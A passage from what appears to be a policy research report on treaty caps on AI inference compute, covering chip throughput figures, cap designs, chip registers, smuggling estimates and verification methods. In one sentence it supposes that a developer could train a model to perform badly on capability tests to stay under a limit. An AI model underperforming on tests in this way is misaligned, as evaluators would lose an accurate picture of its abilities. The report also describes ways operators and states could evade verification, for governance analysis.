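- at 40% utilisation, 3.4 × 10^16 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 43 seconds, or 0.012 chip-hours;
- at 10% utilisation, 172 seconds, or 0.048 chip-hours.

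A published measurement falls between the two. FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype for proving which model produced a reply, handles about 110 Maverick tokens a second on one H100. Pogorelec reports that ordinary serving was about 72 times faster per chip, which implies roughly 7,900 tokens a second. At that rate, a million tokens take about 126 seconds of chip time, at a utilisation of 14%. At the heaviest load in the test, serving was 94 times faster than proving, which reduces the time to 97 seconds and raises utilisation to 18%.

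Utilisation is low largely because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. To generate one token for one user, a chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore process many users' requests in a batch, so that each fetch can be used for many tokens. Larger batches raise the chip's total output, but each user waits longer.

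DeepSeek published figures for its live service from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February 2025. Its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to the copy of the figures in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that the models ran on an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800 chips each. The H800 is a version of the H100 made for export to China, with the same 8-bit rate.

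That comes to about 43,500 chip-hours. The number of tokens per chip-hour depends on which tokens count:

| Tokens counted | Total for the day | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| All input and output | 776 billion | 17.8 million |
| Leaving out cached input | 434 billion | 10.0 million |
| Output only | 168 billion | 3.9 million |

A treaty that limited "tokens" without saying which tokens count could be off by a factor of more than four. Both DeepSeek models have 37 billion active parameters, so the 434 billion tokens the chips processed in a day took about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, not counting attention. That is about 10% of what the chips could have done at their peak rate. At this pace, DeepSeek's inference would have used as much compute as R1's training, 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, in about three and a half months.

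### How far tokens per chip-hour vary

SemiAnalysis runs the same models on different chips. The table below uses the DeepSeek R1 results from its comparisons of the GB200 with the H100 and the GB300 with the H200, and counts input and output tokens together. The last column divides each chip's hourly token count by its rating in H100-equivalents.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | Tokens per second for each user | Million tokens per chip-hour | Million tokens per H100-equivalent hour |
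|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 54 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 1.00 | 77 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 57 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 54 | 22.7 | 9.0 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 77 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 57 | 30.8 | 12.3 |

H100-equivalents don't measure inference capacity well, because output per H100-equivalent (the last column) varies widely between chips even at similar speeds. The GB300 produces six times as much per H100-equivalent as the H100. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic throughput as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it produces more than twice as many tokens.

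*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index rates one GB300 as equal to about 25 H100s for agent work, compared with 2.5 by 8-bit arithmetic, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Wiring alone gives GB300s in linked groups of 72 about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300s in groups of eight, which use the same silicon. A treaty's conversion table would therefore have to list how the chips are connected as well as their type.

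Batch size matters about as much as the chip. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip comparison*, a GB300 using 4-bit numbers handles 12,350 tokens a second when each user gets 95 tokens a second, and 961 when each user gets 240. Output for this one model ranges from 0.8 million tokens per chip-hour at the slowest H100 setting in the table to 44 million at the first of these GB300 settings, a factor of 55.

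The number of tokens a chip produces per hour also depends on the operator's skill. DeepSeek got 10 million uncached tokens per H800 hour, while SemiAnalysis measured 2.7 million per H100 hour at 45 tokens a second per user. DeepSeek's users received only 20 to 22 tokens a second, which allows bigger batches, and the company spread its models over many machines to make those batches efficient.

Software can raise output without changing the chips. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that throughput per chip on a rack of GB300s running R1 rose 2.77-fold in six months. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the same B200 chips. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius in which adding shared storage for cached input gave 3.7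 times as many output tokens per chip-hour. Without the shared storage, 60% of the input processing repeated earlier work.

These differences matter most if an agreement limits one unit and inspectors check another. An inspector who knows only that a site has 10,000 H100s cannot tell from the R1 figures whether the site can process 8 billion tokens an hour or 100 billion. The range is much narrower if the inspector also knows the model, the speed per user and the serving software.

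### How a fixed cap loosens

A fixed cap allows more work each year because better chips and serving software produce more tokens per chip-hour, and better models do more with each FLOP. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply. They found that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Progress in language models has been faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a common scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 216-fold (6^3) in three years, compared with about 4.8-fold at the image-classifier rate.

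Both estimates concern training, and the reduction in inference compute may be smaller. Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. If a developer shrinks both in equal proportion, a 216-fold reduction in training compute makes the model about 15 times smaller (√216), and each token takes about one-fifteenth of the compute to produce. A developer can reduce inference compute further by training a small model on much more text or by having it imitate a larger one. A 15-fold reduction over three years is therefore a cautious estimate, and the reduction would be 216-fold if inference efficiency improved as fast as training efficiency.

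Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent therefore delivered about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. If that continued for three years, the gain would be 5.5-fold, though Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow. A cap on chip-hours would loosen faster than a cap on H100-equivalents, because the operator could swap old chips for new ones. The GB300 came about three years after the H100 and scores 25 times as high on Li's index.

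Multiplying the gains shows how much work of today's quality a cap would allow after three years, relative to now:

| Cap fixed in | From hardware | From better models | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1 | 15 to 216 | 15 to 216 |
| H100-equivalent hours | 5.5 | 15 to 216 | about 80 to 1,200 |
| Chip-hours | 25 | 15 to 216 | about 370 to 5,400 |

On these assumptions, a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would by late 2029 allow as much work of today's quality as 8 million to 120 million H100-equivalents would now. The top of the range is probably too high, since it assumes that inference keeps pace with training and that the hardware gains don't slow. But price data do not rule out large numbers. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, although prices also reflect competition and profit margins. Stewart (2026),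 in *The Epoch Brief*, cites another Epoch AI report, which found that such prices are falling faster than those of any earlier transformative technology.

A cap in tokens avoids the hardware part of the problem, since the count is the same on any chip. But the operator could use its allowance on a larger or better model, and recent models also do more with the same number of tokens. The cap would then loosen, and nobody could detect this by counting tokens.

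### What an adjustment clause would track

To keep a cap's effect steady, the parties would need up-to-date measurements of hardware and of models. For hardware, they could run a fixed set of workloads on every type of chip, specifying the number format, wiring and speed per user, and use the results to revise the conversion table. WEKA and Nebius set suitable rules for their own test, which must use the same workload and service targets for every system, measure the whole serving system, run for at least eight hours and count only successful output. Given the 2.77-fold gain on the GB300, the results of an annual test could be badly out of date after six months.

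For models, the parties would need to track the least compute any available model needs to complete a set of reference tasks at a fixed reliability. They would have to renew the tasks regularly, because developers train models to do well on known tests. They would also have to set rules for counting cached input and rejected draft tokens, or an operator could change its total by counting them differently.

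Secrecy limits both measurements. A laboratory whose private software gets three times as much output from a chip as the reference system has a strong incentive to hide it. If it does, the official ratio understates what its chips can do by a factor of three.

Even with good data, states would find full adjustment hard to accept. The cautious figures above imply that H100-equivalents become about 4.3 times as productive each year, so the cap would have to shrink by 77% annually to hold the amount of work constant. Correcting only for hardware would mean a cut of a little over 40% a year. Rival states might agree to make the hardware cut automatic, since each could run the tests it depends on, and to leave gains from better models to periodic negotiation. Between reviews, the amount of work possible under the cap would still grow by a factor of two and a half to six each year, on the model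 estimates used here.

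## Choosing what a cap would limit

The parties have to choose what the limit applies to, as well as its unit. They could limit how many chips a country owns, how long those chips run models, how much a model may reason about one request, what operators may use models for, which models may run, or how fast data moves between chips. Each choice burdens different people and requires inspectors to check different things.

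| Form of limit | What it restricts | What inspectors must check | Who bears the cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | All AI computing, including training | Number, type and location of chips | Everyone who uses AI chips, and the chips' makers | Countries hide chips |
| Inference chip-hours per year | Time that chips spend running models | Chip count, and the split between training and inference | Users, through higher prices or rationing | Operators relabel inference as training, or save their allowance for a surge |
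| Reasoning budget per request | Tokens spent on one call to the model | Settings and logs of the serving software | Users with hard problems | Users split the work across calls |
| Named purposes | Compute for AI research, for example | What each job was for | AI developers | Developers relabel the work |
| Approved models only | Training new models and running them | Whether every output came from an approved model | Developers, and users who need new or customised models | Approved models produce training data for a hidden site |
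| Hardware limits | Speed of links, or how long memory lasts | Cables, and the devices fitted to them | Operators, and users of image and video models | Developers find training methods that need less communication |

Two detailed proposals for a deal led by the United States and China would leave most inference unrestricted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario built around a 2029 deal called Plan A, which the project recommends. Both proposals aim to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, by restricting training and research while letting people keep using existing models. Caparelli Piochi's proposal at the 2026 ICML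 conference addresses inference directly, calling for declared reasoning budgets, safety tests at those budgets and logs of the models' reasoning, but it doesn't limit how much the models reason.

### Limits on chips and chip-hours

A limit on installed chips would restrict training and inference together. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) lists research questions left open by the scenario, including what would happen if countries limited their stock of AI chips, or the number they add, as they once limited weapons. Inspectors would have to find and count the chips but would not need to know what the chips were doing.

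Such a limit would also make a collapse of the agreement less dangerous. Plan A lets countries keep a lot of compute but forbids them to use it for the research that leads most directly to superintelligence. Larsen cites Tom Davidson's criticism that this compute is "dry tinder" because states could quickly redirect it if the rules broke down. Larsen writes that a version of Plan A that limited compute instead of algorithms might solve this and would be easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own draft, which also leaves the chips in place. If countries decommissioned their chips and the supply chain behind them, a state that wanted to break away might need a decade or more to rebuild.

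An "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Larsen's team estimates that cutting research compute to a tenth would make one six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relation holds for smaller cuts, halving the compute would make it about 1.7 times slower.

The most literal inference cap would limit inference chip-hours per year. Neither MIRI nor the AI Futures Project proposes one, and it would work badly alone. An operator that had used up its allowance could spend the rest of the year training better models on the same chips. It could also train on the outputs of its inference and report that inference as training.

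An annual total allows surges too. Suppose the limit is 876 million chip-hours, enough to run 100,000 chips all year. A country with a million chips could use the whole allowance in 36.5 days, perhaps during a military crisis. A weekly limit would prevent this but would need more frequent checks.

Parties may learn little from the split between training and inference even if, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects, they can verify it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that aggregates such as this split or a model's total training FLOP are too coarse to guard against covert development or deployment. A country could report its inference hours correctly even if it had used them all to run a forbidden model.

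A cap on totals also doesn't limit how much compute goes into one task. SemiAnalysis measured 2 million tokens per chip-hour for DeepSeek R1 at one setting. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would process 4.8 trillion tokens a day. A billion-token run, as long as the largest in Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, would use 0.02% of that. A thousand attempts at the same task would use about five hours of the country's capacity, or about ten hours if the cap were half as large.

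### A reasoning budget for each request

A limit per request is meant to restrict depth directly. Under Caparelli Piochi's proposal, a provider would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one request. Auditors would check this against logs and a signed specification of the API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests. Evaluators would then test the model for dangerous capabilities at the declared maximum, so that the results covered what customers could get. For high-risk uses, providers would also log the model's full reasoning and show it to auditors when asked.

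Caparelli Piochi suggests adding these measures to the EU's code of practice as technical annexes. They would not cap anything, since a provider could declare any budget. A regulator could turn the declaration into a cap by setting a maximum, but the cap would apply only where the provider runs the model. Under the proposal, providers of open-weight models would make a disclosure in the documentation, which would not stop anyone who downloads the model from letting it reason for longer.

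Users can get around a per-request limit by splitting the work. If the limit is 32,000 tokens and a job needs 10 million, the user's software can make 313 calls, each within the limit. After each call, it saves the model's output and includes it, or a summary of it, in the next call.

Agents already work this way. Caparelli Piochi points out that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls, each with extended reasoning. In the coding sessions that Quilici, Shan and Ibarra replayed, the median answer was 413 tokens long, so a limit of 32,000 tokens would not have affected most calls.

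Splitting a task across calls can worsen the results, because the model may lose some of its reasoning between calls. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep only its own notes from turn to turn than when it used OpenAI's features for preserving its reasoning. The two setups may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that a careless split can greatly reduce performance. An operator running its own model can pass all of the reasoning on to the next call, but a customer who never sees the full reasoning cannot.

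A regulator could instead limit tokens per task, but someone would then have to decide which calls belong to the same task. A customer could spread the calls over several accounts or companies, or request the parts of a job separately. If a state runs the model itself, there is no provider to count the tokens. Such a limit might therefore restrain the ordinary customers of a cooperative company, but it would do little in an agreement between rivals.

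### Limits by purpose

An agreement could also restrict what compute is used for without capping the total. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies use less of their compute for research that makes models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. If a company's AI agents do this research, the limit would restrict inference as well as training.

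Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a similar idea in a recent set of recommendations on automated AI research. One aim is to let governments move compute and talent towards inference and new applications, which would slow research by increasing deployment inference rather than capping it.

Inspectors would need to know each job's purpose, which companies would record in a ledger of their workloads. Purpose is hard to establish from outside. An agent that speeds up a company's serving software may also be speeding up its next training run. Dean and Larsen propose a way to separate capabilities research from other research, and argue that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat.

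If the 6% refers to all of a company's compute, a company that reported using 20% for research could really be using 26%. Under Larsen's estimate of how compute affects the pace of research, cutting the research share from 66% to 20% would slow progress about 2.5-fold, and cutting it to 26% would slow progress about 2.1-fold, so the error seems tolerable. Growth is a bigger problem, because a limit on the share does not limit the amount. A company that tripled its compute could use 20% of it for research and have nearly as much research compute as when the share was 66%.

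Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any restriction on the inputs to AI research needs verified reports of how companies allocate their compute, even if the restriction does not mention compute. His example is a rule that delays a company's internal use of a new model. The company could break the rule by running the model on chips that nobody monitors, so auditors have to account for all the chips. The exception is an agreement extreme enough to require switching the chips off.

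### Approved models only

MIRI's draft and the early stage of Plan A restrict which models may exist, and let operators run the permitted ones. Under MIRI's draft, nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so people could keep using R1, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

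The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they would take nine days to do 10^22 FLOP and two and a half years to do 10^24. The limit therefore makes a forbidden training run very slow on any one unmonitored cluster, but it restricts inference much less. At SemiAnalysis' rate of 2 million tokens per chip-hour, the same 16 chips could process about 770 million tokens a day with R1, enough for 15 of AISI's 50-million-token runs.

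At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect the inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, until tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips allow fewer inspections. Where the agreement allows medium-scale training, inspectors would also check that it uses only approved methods.

Plan A begins with an inference-only regime, in which chips may run approved models but may not train new ones. According to Lui's *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026), verified training comes later. The two governments would first move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which the other side's auditors could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology is one to two years away.

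Verifiers under this regime have to establish more than that no training took place. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design on MIRI's website, proposes devices that record the traffic on a data centre's network. The operator commits in advance to a record of its work, and the verifier checks a random sample. Verifiers could also use the design to check that a site ran only approved models, with approved software around them, and did not use them for prohibited purposes.

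An inference-only regime does not limit how much inference operators run, and inference can help to train a model elsewhere. Reinforcement learning needs many practice attempts, which an approved model could generate at a monitored site. If someone managed to send these attempts out, a hidden site with far fewer chips could train on them. An operator could also distil an approved model by training another model to imitate its outputs. Larsen lists the capability gained this way as a quantity that still needs better bounds.

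Approved models can also improve without any training, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize switched its harness. An approved list that names only models would permit such gains, which is a good reason for it to cover the surrounding software too.

The regime also depends on the approved models being safe to run in any quantity. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to control inference too if an existing model could cause a catastrophe through its use or automate much of AI development. They add that such controls would be more invasive, and their draft, published in November 2025, concentrates on preventing the training of such a model. By July 2026, AISI had measured a horizon of 14 hours for frontier models on hacking tasks. A freeze agreed today would therefore allow much stronger models than existed when the draft was published, and the case for some limit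 on their use would be harder to dismiss.

### Hardware limits

Limiting how fast data can move between server racks could slow training without much effect on most inference. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeatedly exchange updates to its parameters. Chips that serve text to users mostly need to receive and send text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes replacing the cables between racks, which carry about 400 GB a second, with connections that carry 100 MB a second. Alternatively, devices on the cables could verify that traffic stays below 100 KB a second.

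For a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, a full update is a terabyte of data. Sending it once takes

- 2.5 seconds at 400 GB a second;
- 2.8 hours at 100 MB a second;
- 116 days at 100 KB a second.

A large training run involves many thousands of such exchanges, so even the middle speed would rule out ordinary methods.

The post supports the 100 KB limit with figures for Google, which had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion text tokens a month. At about 100 H100-equivalents per rack, each rack would average around 6,000 tokens a second, or 25 KB of text at four bytes a token. This average understates the output of a rack used only to serve text, because Google uses some of its chips for other work. DeepSeek's service generated 3.9 million output tokens per chip-hour, or about 430 KB a second for 100 chips before compression, which is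 four times the limit. A limit of 2 MB a second in each direction would be enough for DeepSeek's input and output, and one full update would still take nearly six days.

DeepSeek would also have to reorganise its system, because it spreads each model over many machines that exchange much more than text. Operators could avoid this by fitting each copy of a model into one rack, but they would lose some efficiency. Image and video models and agents that watch a screen would need far more bandwidth.

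Another option is to require operators to erase their chips' memory every few minutes. They would then lose each newly trained version of a model before they could finish copying it to the machines that serve users. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that memory wipes or bandwidth limits would each probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Developers could look for methods that need less communication, such as having each rack train separately and occasionally share compressed updates. The post offers a guess that this would take them at least a year, provided that AI does not greatly speed up the research. That condition may not hold under an agreement designed to keep capable models running.

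### Users and safety researchers

Any cap on total inference would affect people who have nothing to do with the dangers it addresses. A hospital summarising patient records and a state planning cyberattacks would draw on the same allowance, and the state would probably pay more for its share. Safety research also needs inference. AISI had to pay for very long runs to find out how hacking ability grows with token budgets, and companies use models to monitor other models for misuse.

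Exemptions for medicine or safety would help, but operators could mislabel other work to fit any exempt category. Limiting AI research, or permitting only approved models, spares most users more reliably because those rules don't limit the volume of ordinary inference. The burden then falls on developers and on safety researchers whose experiments involve training.

Verification can reduce the harm a treaty does to users. David (in Somerville) (2026) notes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working tools would allow the data centres to reopen for inference, so countries would give up less by signing.

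This helps to explain the growing interest in inference-only verification. Lui considers it useful, particularly for a coordinated pause on training, but warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into it. Training verification, such as checking that a run stays below an agreed number of FLOP, is arguably harder but would let some training continue. MIRI's draft allows supervised runs of up to 10^24 FLOP and so depends on training verification. Any agreement meant to last for years would also depend on it, since scientists will want to train specialised models and users will want models that know about recent events.

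Supporters of the inference-only approach can answer that it comes first because it is easier, and that Plan A goes on to verified training. Some of the work also carries over, since the network recorders and sampling in the design on MIRI's website could help check either kind of rule. Lui's warning applies more to the parts that do not carry over, such as hardware changes that make all large-scale training impractical. If governments made only those changes, they could not later allow a safe training run without losing much of their assurance that no one was doing unsafe ones.

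### Limiting capability instead

Another objection is that compute is the wrong thing to limit. Developers can get more capable models from the same compute by improving their algorithms, so a limit on compute may restrict harmless models and miss dangerous ones. An agreement could instead limit models' capabilities, as measured by tests.

Scher and colleagues recognise the problem and cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. After three years, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one that would take 2.7 × 10^25 today. The largest cluster that inspectors could safely ignore would shrink at the same rate, until even home computers were too powerful to ignore. The draft therefore bans research on better algorithms for general AI, in addition to banning large training runs. Scher and colleagues think such bans are normally a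 bad idea but consider this one necessary.

Capability limits also have weaknesses. A test result applies only to the token budget and harness the evaluator chose, and changing either can change the score a great deal. To stay under a limit, a developer could train its model to do badly on the test. Evaluators also can't test a model until it exists. Scher and colleagues argue that because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, limits should stop training well before they do.

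A state also cannot test a rival's model if it does not know the model exists. Limiting compute has an advantage here, because inspectors can look for the chips. An agreement could use both approaches, with capability tests to decide which models to approve and compute checks to establish that nobody was training or running unapproved ones.

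## Counting and locating the chips

Most limits on inference only work if inspectors know how many chips each country has and where they are. A state that keeps some chips out of the count can run whatever it likes on them, however closely inspectors watch the rest.

### The ceiling on inference

The stock of chips sets an upper limit on how much inference can run in a given period:

inference ≤ chips × hours × utilisation

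In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the AI chips sold to date at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A year has 8,760 hours, so these chips could supply

15 million × 8,760 = 131 billion H100-equivalent hours.

At full speed, that would be about 9.4 × 10^29 operations. At the 10% utilisation DeepSeek achieved, it would be 9.4 × 10^28, or 9,400 times the EU's training threshold. The ceiling is now higher. Another Epoch AI figure implies a stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025, and it grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If the stock kept growing at that rate, it would have passed 50 million by December 2026.

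The ceiling is the most that could run, and actual use may be far lower. Google had roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, and it reported processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month that October. At 2 million tokens per H100-equivalent hour, a low rate for DeepSeek R1, the same chips could have processed 4.4 quadrillion a month, about three times as many. Google used the rest of its capacity for training, research, video and larger models, or left it idle, and its chip count does not reveal how much went to each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how leading developers divide their compute between research, training and inference, but it covers only five of them.

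A ceiling is still useful to an inspector because it doesn't depend on anyone's logs. If 50,000 H100-equivalents are missing, whoever has them can use them for at most 438 million H100-equivalent hours a year. The parties can then decide whether a violation of that size matters.

### Why track chips and not data centres

In a 2024 MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, which they expect to be difficult. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so monitoring only the largest data centres could miss a training run spread over many small ones. Chips are closer to what an agreement regulates, since a data centre may do no AI work. The chip supply chain is also narrow enough to monitor.

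These reasons apply to inference at least as well as to training, because inference is easier to spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart would also monitor data centres, but they expect the chips to be the more reliable target.

Concentration also helps, because fewer governments have to take part. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An agreement between those two would cover about four-fifths of the total.

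### What a register would record

A register would track each chip from the factory until it is destroyed. In outline, Scher and Thiergart's method is to establish where chips are at some starting point, by inspection or by monitoring the factories, and then keep them under observation.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks three components that the leading American chip designers need: advanced silicon wafers from TSMC, TSMC's packaging of several pieces of silicon into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor. Inspectors could check production figures by comparing the records for each component. If a type of chip carries eight stacks of memory and the packaging plant received 800,000 stacks, the plant should report about 100,000 chips, less breakage. Factories normally scrap some of their silicon, so a plant could hide working chips by reporting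 them as rejects. This would be harder if the memory makers reported their deliveries separately.

A printed serial number only identifies the label, which a smuggler can move to another device. A secret key inside the chip is a better identifier. The manufacturer records the matching public key when it makes the chip, and an inspector can later send the chip a random number and use the public key to check the signature it returns.

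**Transfers.** Both seller and buyer report each sale, so a false report by one conflicts with the other's. Customs data already allow a crude version of this check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such gaps can have innocent causes, such as goods travelling through a third country, but this one is large enough to justify an investigation. Customs forms can also be false. In October 2026 Malaysia announced the seizure of $12.2 million of servers that the shipper had declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

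**Inspections.** Inspectors pick serial numbers from the register and ask to see those chips. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of a country's registered chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million. If 0.1% are missing, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. This works only if the operator doesn't have time to bring the missing chips back before the check, and it cannot detect chips that were never registered.

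**Disposal.** A state could report working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere. If it claimed that 5% of a million chips failed each year, it could remove 50,000 a year without creating a discrepancy in the records. Inspectors would have to watch the destruction or collect the part of each chip that holds the key.

Inspectors can use all five kinds of record together to check each country's chip count. The opening stock, plus chips made and imported, minus chips exported and destroyed, should equal the number they find.

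Such a comparison revealed a gap at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia's own check of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips unexplained, though Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) allows that none of them may have reached China. A register would have shown the gap sooner and given each missing chip a number that inspectors elsewhere could look for.

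### How well outsiders count today

No public register of this kind exists, and for most types of chip the makers don't publish exact sales. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's and AMD's reported revenue and divides it among their products. For other makers it pieces together company statements, analysts' reports and press coverage. The quality of the result varies a lot from maker to maker, as its estimates for the third quarter of 2024 show:

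| Chip | Maker | Estimated sales | 90% range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 791,000 | 676,000 to 930,000 | 1.4 |
| MI300X | AMD | 94,000 | 75,000 to 119,000 | 1.6 |
| TPU v5e | Google | 358,000 | 216,000 to 535,000 | 2.5 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 40,000 | 16,000 to 72,000 | 4.4 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 125,000 | none given | – |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 12,500 | 6,250 to 25,000 | 4.0 |

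Totals also change as the data improve. The January count of "more than 15 million" is best treated as a minimum. Three months later, Epoch AI described 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock, which gives the figure of about 22 million. Because the 3% is rounded, the total could be between 19 million and 26 million.

The growth in capacity is clearer than the total. Stewart reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips. For inference, a register would also need to record each chip's memory and wiring, because capacity to run agents has grown much faster than 8-bit compute. Li's estimate of the growth in agent capacity combines uncertainty about sales with uncertainty about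 each chip's performance.

The count is least reliable for Chinese production. Epoch AI gives the same Huawei figures for each of the first three quarters of 2024: 100,000 Ascend 910Bs and 12,500 of the newer 910Cs. This suggests that it divided a yearly estimate into quarters. Epoch AI warns readers not to take its ranges too literally, because it has no revenue figures to support them. Together, the Huawei chips come to about 45,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, around 6% of the H100s and H200s Nvidia sold in the third quarter.

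More recent evidence also points to a large gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. But the capacity of one site is weak evidence of how many chips Chinese factories make in total. A treaty partner would need access to those factories to count the chips, since TSMC's records don't cover them.

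### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI compute at the median, and more than half at the top of the range.

Epoch AI's estimate combines two methods. The first starts outside China, with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing. Epoch AI lowers this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, and gets about 530,000. The second method starts with dealers in smuggled chips inside China. It multiplies their number by the volume each handles, adds an allowance for chips that bypass them, and gets about 700,000.

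The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of diversion. Two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, account for nearly 90% of the known chips. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of it reached China.

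Other estimates fall in the same range. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents across 2024 and 2025. These estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

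Studies that count only documented chips find far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million sent through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the flow, so they help identify smuggling routes but can't be used to estimate the total.

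Smuggled chips would pose a somewhat different problem for an inference agreement than for export controls. A Chinese company that buys them breaks American rules, but selling such chips is legal in China, and the buyer may have no reason to hide them from its own government. Beijing could find and declare these chips if it wanted to, but Washington could not use American export records to tell whether the declaration was complete. Epoch AI's estimate spans a range of 1.3 million H100-equivalents, while China's whole stock is only about 2 million.

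### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a signal quickly. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

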